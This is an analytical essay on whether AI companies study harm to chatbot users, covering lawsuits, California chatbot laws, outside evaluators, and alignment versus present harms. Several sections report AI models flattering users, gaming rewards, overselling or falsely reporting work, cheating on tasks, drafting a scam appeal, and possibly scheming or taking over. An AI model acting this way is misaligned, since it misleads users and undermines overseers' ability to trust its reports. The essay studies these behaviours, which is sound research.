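The project with MIT is the best evidence against the claim that lawsuits prompted company research, but the dates are close. The Setzer suit was filed in October 2024, and OpenAI surveyed its users in November. However, the suit was against another company, and the researchers would have needed more than a few weeks to design the project. OpenAI has not given an exact start date, which would help show whether the project began before the suit.

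Anthropic's studies also count against the claim. None of the suits in the table was against Anthropic, and the Federal Trade Commission did not include the company in its inquiry. Anthropic may have worried that it would be next, but if worry about a lawsuit against a competitor is enough to make research forced, hardly any research on users after 2024 could count as voluntary.

The 120-day plan has the most suspicious date, a week after the lawsuit. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI's mental health roadmap* lists better help in a crisis, parental controls within a month, a council of experts, and reasoning models to answer people in acute distress. A week is very little time to plan all this from scratch, and some of it clearly was not new. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries had already helped OpenAI with mental health conversations, and the company can't have recruited them in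 a week. The lawsuit more likely affected when OpenAI announced the plan, and perhaps how much it promised.

OpenAI's distress estimates are the strongest example of company research that lawsuits and regulation may have prompted. OpenAI published them two months after the Raine suit and two weeks after SB 243 became law. PPC Land reports that companies in the federal inquiry had 45 days from receiving their orders to respond, so a company that received its order on 10 September had until 25 October, two days before OpenAI published the estimates. Staff who had just prepared figures for a regulator could easily have published them, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

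Even in this case, some of the work came earlier. By August 2025, OpenAI had compared how GPT-5 and GPT-4o handled mental health emergencies. The October estimates also covered psychosis and mania, which were not the subject of the Raine suit but had been in the news for months.

### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

News reports, user complaints and lawsuits arrived together in 2025, and each could have prompted the others. The outcry over the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, came four months before the Raine suit. If a newspaper story led a family to sue and a company to start a study, the study could follow the lawsuit without being caused by it.

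Every day from late August 2025 to early January 2026 fell within two months of a legal event in the table, so a study published on a random date in that period would have looked like a response to pressure.

A release can even follow an event by a day and be unrelated to it. Anthropic announced new access for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, the day after the eight states sued OpenAI, but it could not have negotiated that access in a day.

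The federal inquiry covered seven companies, but only OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. The other six faced the same questions and deadline, so pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI published, though OpenAI was also facing the Raine lawsuit.

The best evidence would be internal messages that show when each project began and why. Outsiders may eventually see some, because plaintiffs can demand documents in court, and lawsuits against Meta produced many such records. Until then, the most plausible reading is that pressure made OpenAI publish sooner and add safeguards faster, but did not start its research on users. The claim that companies study harm only when forced is probably false. OpenAI's record fits much better with the weaker claim that they seldom act quickly on what they find unless forced.

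Faster action doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. One of the October 2026 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. This is one alleged case, so it can't show whether such deaths have become rarer.

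### What regulators ask companies to measure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", especially on children, and how they make money from engagement. Critics ask similar questions. The companies must answer, but the FTC issued the orders under a power meant for general studies, so the orders do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

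They also do not require new research. A company that has never studied its users could truthfully say so, though the admission would presumably be embarrassing. The public may wait a long time for the answers, because reports from such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC does not appear to have published one from this inquiry.

California's SB 243 requires companies to report, but the required reports became much less useful as the bill went through the legislature. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) gives the bill's starting date as 30 January 2025. The July draft would have made operators of companion chatbots count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It also required regular outside audits with a public summary. A coalition that included the trade group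 TechNet objected that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit. By September, legislators had removed both counts and the audits, as the California Legislature's next analysis shows.

The loss of the second count matters most because many distressed people will mention suicide to any chatbot they use, while a chatbot that brings it up unprompted has a fault its developer can fix.

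The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from the reports. The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company's count doubles, it may have twice as many users in crisis, a better way of detecting them, or more users overall. A company that detects crises poorly would report a low number even if many of its users were in crisis.

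On its own, SB 243 seems likely to produce mostly paperwork. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could lead to some real research. But the reports can include only the items the law lists, and the rate of suicidal thoughts among users isn't one of them. OpenAI's voluntary estimates, published two weeks after the governor signed the law, were more informative than anything it will require.

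California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed by 39 votes to 0 in the state senate and 64 to 4 in the assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to companion chatbots and covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, among other things. From July 2027, an operator must do the following before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot:

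- assess the risks to children and summarise the results of its tests for each kind of harm
- describe its methods, including any research and outside experts it consulted
- explain why it ran no other tests, if it relied only on public benchmarks
- take and record reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found

This is much closer to a duty to do research. A company that would rather not look for harm now has a legal reason to look, at least where children are concerned. The third requirement helps because public benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to train for. But a company can satisfy it by giving an excuse, and the law sets no standard for how good the tests must be.

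A company could probably meet these requirements with simulated conversations, without finding out how real children fare. The law does require operators to test their controls with representative samples of children and parents by 2028, and every two years after that. That research will show whether families can find and use the safety features, but not necessarily whether children who use them are less lonely, sleep better or stop confiding in the chatbot. The law's assessments do not cover adults, although most of the people OpenAI studied with MIT, and six of the seven in the November 2025 suits, were adults.

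Outsiders will also see little of the work. Companies must publish a "high-level description" of their child safety policies. Independent auditors will check compliance, but the state attorney general can get an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Audit reports on Meta will apparently be confidential too.

### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

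Anthropic's arrangement seems to give one group deeper access, while OpenAI's brings in a wider range of expertise, mostly on frontier risk or how models work. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Transluce is the exception, because it also ran the large test of how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis. OpenAI's agreements could therefore cover harm to ordinary users, but Transluce's past work doesn't show what OpenAI has agreed to let it examine.

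Anthropic's earlier pilot with three outside groups is more relevant to research on users than its arrangement with METR, although the pilot had limits. But METR's staff could check whether Anthropic had unpublished studies of its users, if their remit allowed it, and the company couldn't veto a report that mentioned those studies.

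## Whether harms from products are evidence about alignment

The charge of neglect treats research on users and research on alignment as rivals for the same staff and money. On another view, harms from products are themselves alignment failures, and the first that anyone can observe among real users on a large scale. A company that neglects them would then be neglecting alignment too. The argument has four steps:

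1. Developers can't put "what is good for this person" into a training signal, so they reward something they can measure, such as a rating.
2. The model learns to produce whatever scores well.
3. Where a high score and the person's interests differ, the model harms the person.
4. A more capable model could exploit the same gap in ways that are harder to notice and do far more damage.

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits the first three steps closely, because its training gave too much weight to users' approval. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which is a prediction.

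### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out the mathematics of the second step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. In their analysis, training multiplies the chance of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. When β is small, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a user's false belief get higher rewards on average than answers that correct it. A few endorsing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy when β is large.

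Suppose that endorsing a false belief earns 1 point and correcting it earns 0. The table shows how often two imaginary models would endorse the belief.

| Strength of training (β) | Model that started at 20% | Model that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

The reward for agreeing is the same in every row, so harder training alone turns an occasional fault into the usual response. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. But β measures how hard a company trains a model, not how capable the model is, so the result supports the fourth step only indirectly.

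They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from growing. Such a penalty works only against a bias that developers have already identified.

### Whether people reward flattery

The 2023 Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues was long the main evidence that people sometimes prefer flattery to truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Stanford study in Science, measured both this preference and the harm flattery does. In it, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering one rated its answers about 9% higher but were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

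In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for agreeable answers in the data that developers use for training. In three datasets of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

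The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The first step of the argument therefore depends a good deal on whom a company asks and how.

Some sycophancy doesn't seem to come from rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The models themselves didn't change, so the increase came from something closer to a product feature than to training.

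*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already favoured an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models largely kept their answers when a user objected, but every version with later training gave way more often. Rewards could explain why models give way in conversation, but they can't be the original cause of the deference.

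### Whether small faults spread

The argument is more alarming if a model that learns one harmless-looking trick goes on to worse ones. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that models trained on easy ways to game a task, starting with sycophancy, sometimes went on to tamper with their own rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result, in which models that learned reward hacking also became more misaligned on broader tests, while models that never learned it did not. Training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable largely prevented this broader misalignment.

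Evidence that cheating on tasks spreads is only weak evidence that a chatbot which flatters its customers will come to deceive its developers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking. But in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani found that methods for making a model's answers more consistent reliably reduced reward hacking and made sycophancy worse. They suggest that this is because a hack works only in particular cases, while agreeing with the user works almost everywhere.

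In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied pressures closer to those on a commercial product. They trained models to win sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. The last figure may be so large partly because disinformation was rare to begin with, and simulated buyers may be easier to fool than real ones. Still, the training rewarded the models only for results that a marketing department would want, not for lying.

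### OpenAI's search for misalignment in real conversations

OpenAI has treated ordinary product failures as misalignment. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company used reasoning models to judge past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it. The models searched for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar cases, so nobody had to list the possible faults in advance.

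ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec in conversations where the mood worsened. In one, it promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT admitted this. In another, a user wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT wrote a polished appeal, although it had earlier cautioned against asking for money.

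Stronger judges were better at finding real faults without raising false alarms. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to those of human experts. If this trend continues, companies will find it easier to detect such faults as their models improve.

"Twice as likely" is hard to interpret because Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If the mood worsened in 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those broke the rules compared with 1% of the rest, the search would cover two violations and miss nine.

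A bigger limitation is that the search begins with unhappy users, while some of the worst harms leave people pleased. OpenAI caught the gift card request only because the messages expressed distress, and it would probably have missed a cheerful scammer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings to Claude conversations that could distort their judgement. People may also be delighted when ChatGPT confirms their delusions. OpenAI could find some of the harms it misses by running the same judges on a random sample of all conversations.

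OpenAI's definition of misalignment is also very broad. One of Sheahan's seven examples is a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. If that counts as misalignment, product faults are evidence about alignment almost by definition, and the useful question is which of them are also evidence about more dangerous systems.

### Business decisions, scheming and hidden aims

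The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that GPT-4o's flattery was deliberate. In his view, the model was meant for people who were new to AI or wanted to chat, while the less flattering o3 was for professionals, who would have found flattery annoying. If a company knowingly sells a flattering model because customers like it, the model is doing what its makers want, and the failure is one of business ethics rather than alignment.

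This fits the decision to restore an earlier sycophantic version better than it fits the April update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. For the April update, OpenAI used A/B tests as a measurable proxy for what users needed, and the tests misled the company as well as the model.

A company's deliberate choice can also be evidence of how it will act later. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research in April 2026, suggests that today's faults indicate how sloppy AI companies will be when rushed, and perhaps how misleadingly they will describe their models. A company that trusts good metrics over its testers' unease might do the same with a far more dangerous model.

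Flattery differs from scheming, though. A scheming model would pretend to share its developers' aims so that it could pursue its own later, whereas GPT-4o openly did what its training had rewarded. Greenblatt accepts this distinction. In Greenblatt's experience, recent Claude models often oversell unfinished work, play down problems and cheat on very hard tasks, probably because training rewarded the appearance of success, but they don't seem to have coherent hidden goals.

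Greenblatt replies that the same training could eventually produce schemers. Companies keep the training methods whose models behave well with customers. They would therefore keep a method that produced a model that games its training but hides the habit afterwards, and a schemer is one such model. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has happened in a product.

The reply also covers fewer product harms than critics might like. Greenblatt guesses that much of GPT-4o's role in users' delusions came from the model going along with the user's mood, as in role-play, and that this is mostly unrelated to overselling. If so, a coding assistant that falsely reports success is better evidence about future alignment than many of the cases now in court, though those cases involve much more harm.

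The most serious objection comes from alignment researchers, who doubt that fixing a chatbot's tone teaches anything about systems that hide their aims. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned and thinks the faults found so far are the easy kind, because people can read what the model wrote and see that something is wrong. Hubinger worries most about training agents to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which developers had hardly begun to do at the time.

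Jan Leike, now also at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple additions to training nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour in Claude. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still understand what the models do. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) similarly warns against mistaking a friendlier Claude for progress on making a superintelligence safe.

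The researchers seem right about fixes, since a company that fixes flattery by collecting examples of it learns little about a fault that produces no visible examples. But a failure to fix flattery can still be informative. If developers can't stop a model from pleasing its graders even when ordinary users notice the result within a day, they have less reason to trust the same methods on a model whose work nobody can check. Good behavior with customers would be much weaker evidence that the methods work, because a model that hid its aims could behave well too.

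Flattery is also a mild case of the hard problem in alignment. If someone asks a chatbot whether a mistaken belief is true and it says yes, they can't tell from the reply that anything went wrong.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers fixed

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment gives some idea of how well a fault can be fixed when it is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and tried again after seeing the score.

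Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. The agents closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the fault. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20%, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

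Several of the ten faults, including hallucination, privacy violations, social bias and unwarranted confidence, matter to customers. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Cost is therefore becoming a poor excuse for leaving a well-measured fault in a product.

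However, the experiment involved no customers. It defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief, so a model could get a perfect score and still praise someone's cruel message to a former partner. The ten faults did not include emotional reliance or reinforcing delusions. Anthropic acknowledges that the faults were narrower than those in production, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

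The agents' scores also didn't always measure what they were meant to. When the researchers required more novel methods for reducing sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the target tests but worse in an open-ended audit. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that when research is hard to check, AI agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody detects. Anthropic reduced that danger by choosing faults that already had good tests. Harm that takes a year of daily conversations to appear has no such test, so the agents would have no reliable score to improve until someone had followed real users long enough to develop a test.

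## The dispute over future risks and present harms

A company could admit that it does little research on harm to its users and defend this by arguing that future systems might do far more damage. Many critics reject that defence and think talk of future systems is part of the problem.

### The distraction critique

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, objected to the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They said that the harms of AI are "real and present", and that people and companies cause them by deploying automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency,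 accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The critics' objection is partly about blame. In their view, treating the danger as a future machine with its own aims implies that no company has yet done anything wrong, when companies are already responsible for the dangers of products they chose to sell.

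Alex Hanna and Bender listed present harms in Scientific American later that year, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Most of these harms fall on people subjected to someone else's use of AI. A chatbot company could end its customers' dependence without reducing any of these harms, so the critique supports more research on AI in use generally, only some of which concerns a chatbot's customers.

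*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent version of the critique, in which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Such a gap can arise even if no one is trying to distract the public. For example, an agency that asks companies only about biological weapons won't learn how their products affect lonely users.

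### The case for putting future risks first

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, made the opposing case with unusual urgency in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%.

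Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. On joining, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to make the risk acceptable (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, which is also how ChatGPT learned to flatter its users.

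His percentages are one expert's judgement, but the argument holds even if they are far too high. If the risk over the next year were 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure, and a takeover would kill one person in ten, the expected death toll would still be about 800,000. Some sceptics also accept a risk above 0.1%. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have argued that AI is easy to control, still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%.

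The size of a problem doesn't determine where one more researcher would do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three factors to estimate that:

- **Scale:** good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Solvability:** share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

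The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later workers achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. The table uses 10% as an illustrative share.

| People already working on the problem | Increase from one more person | Share that person solves |
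|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.014% |

The eleventh person to work on a problem achieves nearly 100 times as much as the 1,001st. A problem that already has 1,000 people working on it would therefore have to be nearly 100 times as important, or as easy to solve, as a problem with ten people to justify adding the next recruit there.

### Neglected by the world, the field or the company

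Frontier risk looks neglected compared with other global problems. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, cites a 2025 count of 1,100, and thinks the number is now a few thousand by a wider definition. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. But this comparison doesn't show whether an AI company should assign its next researcher to frontier risk or to a study of ChatGPT's users.

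Within computer science, harm to users' minds looks more neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard found more than 2,000 papers on AI safety at the main conferences in 2025 and only ten on cognitive or mental health, though many of the 2,000 concern present faults such as toxic language rather than frontier risk. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that someone could exploit this by choosing a convenient definition. Dependence on chatbots is a narrow problem, so a fair comparison would be with an equally narrow one, such as how to control a model that is working against its makers. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on that problem between 2022 and mid-2024.

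Whether a company's next hire should work on alignment or on user harm depends on how many people already work on each, which outsiders don't know. Suppose 200 people work on alignment and ten on user harm, and each doubling of either team solves the same share of its problem. One more person working on user harm would then solve about 19 times as large a share of that problem as one more person on alignment would solve of the alignment problem. The company should still hire for alignment if it thinks frontier risk is 1,000 times as important as user harm, but not if it thinks the ratio is ten.

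Christiano's estimates make the first ratio plausible, so neglectedness alone can't show that a company has its priorities wrong. The formula may also mislead for small teams. 80,000 Hours says increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problems. A team of five might manage a year-long study of heavy users that one person couldn't easily run, so the first recruit could achieve less than the fifth.

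### Whether extinction headlines distract the public

"Distraction" could mean that the public stops worrying about present harms, that money and staff go elsewhere, or that lawmakers regulate the wrong things. There is good evidence only on the first of these.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

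The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. That difference was not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such fall.

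The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because reading five headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. A survey respondent can also rate both kinds of risk highly, while a company with one vacancy has to choose what the new person will study. The public doesn't decide how companies spend their research budgets, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

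Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that public concern rises when messages are about harms that affect people more directly, such as lost jobs or damaged mental health.

### Whether money and staff have moved

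There is little evidence that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find none, and think it more likely that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the team isn't neutral, but ChatGPT seems the better explanation.

Work on present concerns can still attract large sums. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a five-year programme by ten foundations that averages $100 million a year and covers labour, democracy, education and other subjects. Nobody can tell how much the foundations would have given without news coverage of extinction risk, and the programme may pay for very little research on chatbot users.

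The growth in staff working on catastrophic risk would be evidence of distraction only if those people would otherwise have studied present harms. Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of conference papers rose steeply between 2020 and 2025 while the share on ethics held roughly steady, which suggests that the new safety researchers mostly didn't displace ethics researchers. But ethics' share fell at the machine learning and language conferences, where AI companies are most likely to recruit.

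The best evidence that concern about catastrophe distracts a company from present harms comes from OpenAI's release rules rather than its budget. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had extensive tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but none for sycophancy. The criteria in its Preparedness Framework also exclude most gradual harms to ordinary customers. Concern about catastrophe evidently influenced what OpenAI treated as a reason to stop a launch. Without that concern, though, OpenAI might have had fewer tests of every kind.

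### Whether lawmakers have looked the wrong way

The claim about regulation is the weakest of the three, at least in California. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the state's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models in 2024 but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. California has since passed two laws on companion chatbots. When legislators removed the audits from the first of these, SB 243, the industry's recorded objection was about cost, not extinction.

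The critique applies better to international meetings. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, though they think this is normal for a meeting about global problems.

### Whether ideas or commerce shaped company research

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology for what companies study. They argue that research on alignment and evaluation grew out of a philosophy in which the model itself is the source of danger. This explanation is plausible, because a researcher who fears a model's hidden aims will examine the model rather than interview its customers.

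Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet they published nearly as small a share of papers on high-risk uses as companies did. Any explanation that applies only to companies therefore accounts for little of the neglect. Strauss and colleagues write that the philosophy eventually reached universities too, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, a low share at either companies or universities counts as a sign of the philosophy, and it's hard to see what result would count against this explanation.

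A better test would compare the universities with one another. If ideas about existential risk push out research on products in use, Berkeley and Stanford should do less of this research than New York University or Carnegie Mellon. Strauss and colleagues have the data for this comparison but report the high-risk papers only for the universities as a group.

A comparison of companies, though a rougher test, counts against the ideological explanation. Swoboda and colleagues recall that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Yet Meta cut back its research on its own users after the 2021 leak, while Anthropic, which is far more worried about catastrophe, has published several studies of how people use Claude, some of them unflattering. The two companies differ in many other ways,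 including Meta's dependence on advertising, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The companies' choice of alignment topics also looks at least partly commercial, because the largest group of papers that Delaney and colleagues counted was about training with human feedback, which also improves products. A more mundane explanation, which also applies to universities, is that studying people over time takes far longer than testing a model.

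### What only a company can study

The formula applies to someone who is free to choose where to work, but a company has obligations to its customers. A carmaker that suspects its brakes are faulty has to investigate, even if the money would save more lives if spent on malaria prevention, because it made the cars and profited from selling them. A chatbot company likewise owes its users some effort to find out whether its product harms them, even if a rogue superintelligence would be far worse.

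An AI company's duty to research harms from its products is stronger because outsiders can't do the studies that need its conversation logs or an experiment inside the product.

It could meet part of the duty by letting others in. Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses, a company would supply three streams of data through a secure connection:

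- event logs with mathematical privacy protection
- records of how the system handled each request
- details of the model, such as its version, training methods and known limits

Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, the companies would get some protection from lawsuits, much as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Researchers could then link a change in users' behaviour to a particular model, but they would still need the company's help to run an experiment inside the product.

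Companies can reply that they alone also have access to unreleased models. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control, so a study of customers might begin too late. The reply is correct, but it gives companies a duty to study unreleased models in addition to their duty to study products already in use.

Companies should give priority to research that outsiders can't do, which means testing unreleased models and comparing how different versions affect real users. Academics can survey people about loneliness, and a university with enough computing power could use the small open models that Anthropic's automated researchers worked on.

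### Whether both kinds of work can grow

Many people reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing future risks. A policy group quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that regulators must deal with both, and should do so together to avoid inefficient specialisation.

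Money is hardly an obstacle to studying users. Paying 5,000 people $100 each to answer questions for a year would cost $500,000. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI was earning that much from advertising about every four and a half hours. Staff would add to the cost, but psychologists who can run such a study would seldom otherwise be researching how models work internally. The same records can also be used to study both present harms and future risks. For example, OpenAI searched old conversations for misalignment and found ChatGPT helping with what looked like a romance scam.

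A year-long study could still finish in time to matter, even for someone who shares Christiano's fears. A 10% chance of takeover within a year leaves a 90% chance that people will still be using chatbots under human control when the results arrive. Even a 50% chance of takeover within three years would only halve the value of research that becomes useful after that, which is a poor reason to skip research that costs so little.

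Research on future risks and research on present harms do compete for senior managers' attention and for time before a launch. Attention and time are scarce mainly because companies are racing to release better models. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would also help anyone studying users, because a year-long study is much easier to interpret if the company doesn't replace the model every few months.
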